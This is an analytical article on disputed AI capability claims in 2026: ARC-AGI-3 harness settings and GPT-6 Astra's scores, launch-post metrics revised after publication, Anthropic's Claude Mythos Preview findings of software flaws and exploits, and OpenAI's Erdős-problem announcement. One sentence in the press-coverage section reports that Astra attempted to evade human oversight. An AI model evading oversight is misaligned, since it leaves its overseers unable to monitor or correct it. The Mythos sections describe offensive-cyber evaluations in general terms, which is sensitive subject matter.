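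Models like Sol write private reasoning before they reply. The official harness kept the reply for the next turn but discarded the reasoning. After every move, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is about 42 pictures of the board, while people take around 50 actions to complete one level of one public game.

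Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaced old messages with a summary instead of deleting them, as the official harness did. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison favored Sol because Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

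OpenAI was mostly right about the harness, and François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. He told OpenAI that general-purpose settings were "fair game" if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were still not allowed. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

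Chollet's distinction matters because a purpose-built harness can change a score far more than OpenAI's two settings did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. They report 95.35% for Sol on the public games. They also used a higher reasoning effort to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises the total a little even without the higher effort.

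Such gains may not carry over to other games, so a near-perfect public score is weak evidence of a model's ability. Before launch, ARC Prize took a Duke University harness built around three public games and tried it on the rest of the public set. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

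### Two results on launch day

ARC Prize used both approaches to test Astra. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (to nearest $100) | Adapter cost (to nearest $100) |
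|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores are the best in their columns and come from different levels of effort. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and even the run with no reasoning effort scored 96.7%, 34 points above the best Standard run. If private reasoning was really off in that run, Astra had none to retain, and most of the gain would have to come from how the adapter preserves the history of play. ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two settings, so the table isn't enough to determine where the gain came from.

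Oddly, Astra's Standard score was lower at low effort than at none. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning puts all its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model at low effort does some of its reasoning in private, and that part is lost. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's complaint.

The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. But the 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

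At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. The organization now writes that this holds for brute-force methods, but that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it understands a game.

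### How 99.9% ended up beside 7.8%

A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", but it doesn't mention the 62.7% or that Sol and Opus 5 ran with the Standard harness. OpenAI used Sol's score as a baseline even though it had argued five weeks earlier that the Standard harness made Sol look much worse than it was.

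On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8% and a lead of 55 points. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at high effort, where it scored 30.2% and Astra scored 54.8%. With OpenAI's settings, the nearest available comparison is Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 38.3%. Sol's score comes from the easier public games, so Astra's lead with the settings was probably more than 60 points. Comparing Astra's score with the settings to Sol's score without them gives a gap of 92 points, which exaggerates an already very large lead.

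Several writers reported this accurately on the first day. Franzen (2026), who had an early draft of OpenAI's post that gave the score as 98.6%, warned in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the comparison "isn't straightforward". Willison (2026) gave both scores with their costs in *GPT-6 Astra*. Buntz (2026) led with the lower score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

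The launch report from the technology news site The Next Web compared scores of 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The next day, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026) reported that Astra had reached human parity on an independently run benchmark. The caveat in the headline was about Astra's attempts to evade human oversight.

The Next Web later corrected both articles in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It said its coverage had mixed two tests and that the right comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which it still called "an enormous jump". Few outlets correct themselves this openly, but the new headline gave the harness too much credit. With the same two settings, Sol had scored below 40% on easier games, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% came from the model. The Next Web also wrote that a harness from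 the chipmaker Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. According to Franzen, Nvidia's result was on the public games, so this comparison mixes two sets of games.

Some later coverage was too sceptical. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* said that independent researchers and benchmark creators were warning that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". That does not describe the ARC-AGI-3 result, for which OpenAI's settings changed what the model could remember but included no advice about the games.

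### Five metrics that changed after publication

OpenAI also revised other numbers in its launch post within hours. Fortune found that five metrics had changed between saved copies of the page, including the FrontierMath scores for rival and older models, which fell and then recovered. The last column here shows a later version of the post.

| Metric | Model | First version | Evening of 3 September | Later version |
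|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
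| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Three of the five metrics returned to their original values. One of the two lasting changes added 0.2 points to Astra's score, and the other raised the scores of two Anthropic models. The Next Web thought the changes ran "mostly one way", but the ExploitBench revision narrowed Astra's lead. The changes were probably not a deliberate attempt to flatter Astra. Still, the version with half the hallucination rate and a lower Anthropic score in mathematics was online on launch evening, when journalists were writing about the model.

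OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate for the models people can use. Its explanations for the scores on ExploitBench, an internal test of exploiting recent browser flaws, don't quite match. It first told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to the later version of the post, OpenAI instead calls the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit and says that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

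Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination benchmark. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be chance. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data and evaluation company, was not surprised by late changes, because the model and the test settings often keep changing until the final days. He suggested that companies say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score, which would have answered most of the questions about Astra.

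ARC-AGI-3 was not one of the five, but its score rose from 98.6% in the draft that journalists received to 99.9% in the published post. The two scores match ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort, respectively. OpenAI says in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the company probably replaced one genuine result with a better one. Some of the gain may be luck, as with the 27 variants of Llama 4, but here luck would add a point or two at most.

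### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because the harness gives all models the same information and lets each decide what to write down. ARC Prize doesn't want to measure how much human ingenuity went into the surrounding software, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI responds that a minimal harness is also a choice and can handicap a model. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that ability, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures the models in a setup few customers use. ARC Prize's human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

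OpenAI has the better argument when a customer is deciding what to buy, because the settings are documented, any developer can turn them on, and they made the runs cheaper. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but it isn't neutral, even though it runs the same software for everyone. It puts a model that depends on its private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that keeps good notes.

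ARC Prize now publishes both scores, although in March it had planned to use no harness for official scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two conditions, and it has promised to label each result. But its summary page, *Results*, has only one ARC-AGI-3 column, which shows the higher score for the leading models, so a reader who sees only that page could easily repeat September's mistake.

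Later models have large gaps too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard scores from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The top-ranked model depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. Fable may be better at the games or just at leaving itself useful notes, and we can't tell which from these scores. A practical reason to keep the Standard harness is that the best scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish the leading models.

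### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes a more cautious version from the same briefing, in which he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, one of OpenAI's main partners, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

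ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had celebrated as "saturated", disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. In its post on Astra, it wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal and don't represent the open-ended real world. ARC Prize says it made clear at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard in response to Astra's result.

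ARC Prize was just as clear that the result was important. The same post calls Astra's performance "a major milestone worth celebrating" and a step change in what frontier models can do. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says much the same in a quotation in OpenAI's launch post. Writers who quoted only ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI left out this part of its judgement. According to Faisal, the foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

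Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no score could settle the matter, because AGI has no stable definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently come close to agreeing with her when he called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

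OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A puzzle score is weak evidence of that ability, and results from tests of paid work were mixed. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had gained about 80 Elo points (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) on long knowledge-work tasks. It had lost roughly as many on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. Astra scored 61 on the firm's overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

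## Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the general public. The company said Mythos was too good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take it over. Some security specialists praised the decision and others called it a publicity stunt. The debate often mixed up three questions: whether Mythos had this ability, whether other models had it too, and whether the ability justified restricting access.

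### What Anthropic claimed

The figure most people remember comes from Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to the page, Anthropic had used Mythos over a few weeks to identify "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser and in other important software. Another sentence on the page is worded more carefully and claims thousands of high-severity flaws, "including some" in every major operating system and browser.

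The evidence was in a technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post described a few flaws that the makers of the software had already fixed. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine remotely. Another, in FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let an outsider take complete control of certain servers.

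The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked Mythos to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and test for possible flaws. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but Linux's layered defences prevented the model from exploiting any of them.

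Outsiders could check very little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of several unreleased reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that it existed in the same form in April by recomputing its hash. The hash can't show that the flaw was serious or that there were thousands more.

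Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have equally capable models, so defenders needed a head start. It also said it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

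### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Soon afterwards, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

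The harder exercise simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The results may also understate what Mythos could do with more computing power, because it was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on the length of an attempt.

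Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and that Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. It concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access, but it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

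flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a polemical blog post, turns this into a claim that the model wins only where defences are absent. AISI did not test that. The post has better support in a disclosure from Anthropic's own system card, which says that Mythos found no new exploits in a properly configured and patched test environment.

AISI's first results also came from an early checkpoint of Mythos, which seems to have been noticeably weaker than the version Anthropic announced on 7 April. The same is true of METR's measurements of how long a task Mythos could complete. In late May Anthropic reported that Mythos had become the first model to solve both of AISI's simulations from start to finish. The newer checkpoint is the most likely reason for the improvement, so people who cite 3 out of 10 as Mythos's limit are probably describing a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

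### How many of the "thousands" were real?

AISI's test showed that Mythos could attack weak networks, but it did not measure how many unknown flaws, or zero-days, Mythos had found. flyingpenguin pointed out that the model's 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days, and quoted Tom's Hardware's complaint, in a headline, that the "thousands" were based on "just 198 manual reviews".

Contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic then extrapolated to the rest. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, but the extrapolation also depends on the 198 reports being typical. They may not have been, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay that the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote with David Lie, also points out that Anthropic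 had not said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist.

On 22 May Anthropic answered part of this in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then Mythos had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own count | 6,202 |
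| Assessed by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to receive some of the 530 reports before anyone had checked them, so not every row is strictly a subset of the row above it. Still, finding more than a thousand confirmed serious flaws in a few months of scanning is remarkable. If the remaining candidates are confirmed at the same rate, the total will be nearly 3,900, and the claim of "thousands" will have been correct. Anthropic also says its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but that figure is the sum of the partners' own counts, which outsiders can't check.

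The severity ratings did less well. In April, reviewers agreed with Mythos's exact rating 89% of the time. By May, they had confirmed only 62% of its high and critical ratings. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the April sample gave too favourable an impression.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* calculated that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate flaws. About 91% of the reviewed candidates were real, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon among the findings Anthropic chose to send out. The false-alarm rate for everything Mythos produced before filtering is still unknown.

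In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the small number of patches. Anthropic had offered three explanations: the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. These explanations are plausible, since most open-source maintainers are volunteers. But they also weaken the case for the project, because finding a flaw doesn't protect defenders until someone fixes it.

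### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the browser Firefox, had the staff to fix the bugs Mythos found. Its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 security bugs identified with "an early version" of Mythos, according to the Mozilla statement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). So although using an early checkpoint limited some test results, it was still good enough to produce the best-known practical success.

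Critics disputed the count because it doesn't match Firefox's published security advisories. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find into a few shared entries. Three such entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs rather than 271 because they also include bugs that Mozilla found by other means. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, so that outsiders could judge their quality.

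The count of 271 therefore looks sound, but a single bug usually isn't enough to break into Firefox, because an attacker has to combine several to get past the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla also rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, and doesn't normally check whether anyone could exploit it. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. Mozilla did fix bugs much faster, though, going from 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

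Mythos was only part of the reason for that jump. Anthropic compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, found for Firefox 148. Between the two releases, Mozilla built its own harness for directing models and filtering their reports, and it credits both the harness and the better models. Running both models in the same harness on the same version of Firefox would separate the two effects, but nobody has published such a test.

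A second Firefox number, 181, caused more confusion. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos produced working exploits in 181 of 250 runs, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Schneier and Lie wrongly described this as 181 usable attacks on flaws that Mythos had found. As flyingpenguin noted from the system card, almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws, and the success rate dropped from 72.4% to 4.4% without them. The test also left out the browser's main protections.

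flyingpenguin concludes that the advance over earlier models was close to nothing. That goes too far. Opus 4.6 had the same two flaws available and almost never completed an exploit, and a real attacker needs only one that works. The test is good evidence that Mythos could finish exploits that earlier models left incomplete, and poor evidence that it could do so with most flaws. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, noticed something similar in its own code. Earlier models could describe an interesting bug but stopped before showing that anyone could use it, while Mythos could link several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

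### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

The most influential challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the parts of the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Mythos costs $25 per million for input alone. Only one model fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it.

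These results spread quickly among sceptics, including the writer Cal Newport, who advises readers to discount AI companies' claims. Many people took them to mean that a cheap model could have done what Mythos did, which Fort had not claimed. He had given the models the right piece of code, often with a hint about what to consider, and said so in his caveats. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search before a model looks at the code, and that the quality of this system matters more than the model.

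A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with seven models, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. A model that reports a flaw in almost any code will get 8 out of 8 on code that really is flawed. In a program with 10,000 functions, only one of them flawed, a model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound ones would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. The false alarm rate may well be lower on ordinary code than on newly repaired code, but recognising a flaw in an isolated function is clearly much easier than finding it in a whole program.

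Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, tried to make the task more realistic. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file that contained each flaw, with no hints. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, and the three leading commercial models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time.

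Semgrep's test is a good answer to the popular version of AISLE's argument, but it doesn't show that Mythos could do something the older models couldn't. Zero successes in eight tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and the company hasn't said how many of them found the well-known flaw. An older model that found it once in a hundred tries would probably have failed Semgrep's test but still have been useful to an attacker who could run it many times.

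A third company, Vidoc Security, got different results by splitting the code into chunks and having models review each one. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found a flaw in another program, Botan, in all three runs. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* concludes that the abilities Anthropic pointed to were already publicly available.

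That is mostly convincing for detection, at least when someone supplies a good harness and knows roughly where to look. None of the three companies tested whether older models could build the finished exploits. Fort asked his models only to reason about how an exploit might work, and he accepts that Mythos may differ from them in its ability to build one. Semgrep's *Mythos* also calls exploits, rather than detection, the model's biggest advance.

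### One flaw in curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. The access never came, and eventually someone else ran the scan and sent him a report. As Stenberg (2026) recounts, it listed five "confirmed" security flaws in 178,000 lines of code. His team decided that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real flaw of low severity. The report also described about 20 bugs that weren't security problems, with hardly any mistakes.

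Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence of a significant advance over other AI tools. He cautioned that curl is only one program, and that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in it, so the easy bugs were gone.

Later discoveries undercut the reply from Mythos's defenders that there was little left to find. Stenberg remarks in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that "countless people" had told him that curl is among the most closely examined programs in existence. His post prompted a wave of further searching, and the next release fixed 18 flaws, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been there for 25 years. AISLE (2026) reports that its system found six. If most of the 18 were already in the code in early May, as seems likely, the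 Mythos scan missed nearly all of them.

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort wrote in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that within days AISLE had found six more flaws.

AISLE had the advantage of experience, since it had been finding flaws in curl since 2025 and says the project uses its product. Stenberg doesn't know how much computing the May scan of curl used, so a longer or better-directed scan might have found more. The curl results are still a counterexample to the idea that Mythos was far ahead of everything else at finding flaws. They are less relevant to its ability to write exploits, because nobody asked it to write any for curl.

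### Mythos and GPT-5.5

Many sceptics also argued that it made little sense to restrict access to Mythos when OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, was equally good. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos was only slightly ahead.

These benchmarks measure general hacking or work on known flaws, while Anthropic's main claim was about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Two other tests are closer to that claim, and Mythos led on both. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found Mythos substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in web applications when both had only the source code. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos gained full control through 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5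 through one or two.

ExploitBench is the best evidence that Mythos was ahead of its rivals in the spring of 2026. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, but a gap this large is hard to explain by favouritism. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper, and XBOW thought it the better choice for most purposes. Customers who want to find ordinary flaws at a reasonable price can therefore ignore the gap, but it matters when deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a working exploit does far more damage than a list of possible bugs.

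### Warnings of danger as marketing

Stenberg called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". A company that warns its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. In April, Schneier and Lie had called Anthropic's restraint "evidence of seriousness", but by June Schneier was less generous. He complained that many press outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and wrote that the resulting belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was simply untrue. The curl results support him, but XBOW's do not.

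Anthropic gained from the warning. It planned to charge five times as much for Mythos as for Opus 4.6 once the free credits ran out. flyingpenguin notes that the $100 million in credits can be spent only on Anthropic's product, so the partners who praised Mythos were using it for free. Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to hold Mythos back. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If that is right, Anthropic gave up less by restricting access than it seemed to.

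Several of the critics also had products to sell. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Schneier reportedly advises the company. In October 2026 AISLE announced that it was joining Cohere, which develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Semgrep and Vidoc Security sell code scanning. Stenberg doesn't sell a scanner, though several companies, including Anthropic, scan curl for free. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each test was set up, but they don't make the results wrong. Fort's published transcripts let readers examine his prompts and see the hints in them.

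Anthropic's warning could be true even if it was also good advertising. The company's motives matter less than whether Mythos gave attackers something they couldn't already get and whether defenders used the delay. ExploitBench suggests that Mythos did offer attackers something new. Firefox's well-staffed team was able to use the time, but the 75 patches show that much of the open-source world could not.

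Schneier and Lie objected that the restriction let one private company decide whose software to protect first. They worried about the software in medical devices, industrial equipment and regional banks, which is less well represented in the model's training data and whose makers were mostly not among the first 50 organisations given access. They wanted independent audits and funded access for academic researchers. The restriction also limited who could check Anthropic's claims, as Stenberg found when his access did not arrive.

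On balance, a short delay in release was defensible. Anthropic had good evidence that the model could write exploits unusually well, and it said it did not have adequate safeguards. The case for delay did not depend on the headline claim of thousands of flaws, most of which nobody outside the company could confirm.

### Later models and the attacks of autumn 2026

Any lead Mythos had in finding flaws didn't last long. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested 17 model configurations on one common type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the data they ask for. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, found 24.4%. Mythos did better on false alarms, ranking fifth.

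The ranking calls for some caution because Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Semgrep also found that the share of flaws detected by a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the harness. The test didn't cover exploits. It does show that by late summer "Mythos-class" had become a sales term with no clear meaning, and that restricting Mythos no longer prevented anyone from doing this kind of flaw-finding.

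Anthropic had loosened its restrictions by then. In June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and it later released another powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. In October it opened three levels of access to its models' strongest cyber abilities for security professionals who pass its checks. This is roughly the gradual release it had promised in April.

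Attacks using AI also increased. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Sceptics who had dismissed the whole danger as advertising were therefore partly wrong.

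The attacks differed somewhat from what Anthropic had warned about, though. The British agency said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That is closer to AISI's finding that Mythos could overrun weakly defended networks than to the image of a machine producing endless zero-days. The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so they did not need Mythos.

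The autumn attacks are mixed evidence on whether Anthropic was right to restrict access. They support its prediction that such abilities would soon spread, and therefore its argument for giving defenders a head start. But most of the attacks relied on weaknesses that organisations already knew how to remove, so their outcomes did not depend on how many zero-days Glasswing's partners had fixed. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, when Firefox still contained those 271 bugs.

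## OpenAI's announcements of mathematical results

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than most of what AI companies announce, because outsiders can read them without access to the model. OpenAI made a series of mathematical claims between October 2025 and October 2026, and over that year it got much better at showing that its proofs were correct. Most disputes were about whether a result was new, whose ideas it used and how the model had found it.

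### The Erdős problems, October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president who led its work on science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks which of Paul Erdős's problems are still open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When Bloom lists a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed, in which other mathematicians had already solved the ten problems.

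Mark Sellke, who helped run the searches, had accurately reported solutions to problems "listed as open", but Weil presented the problems as unsolved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions in the literature. Bubeck said this was still an achievement because searching the literature is hard. His point was fair, since Bloom knows these problems better than almost anyone and had missed all ten papers.

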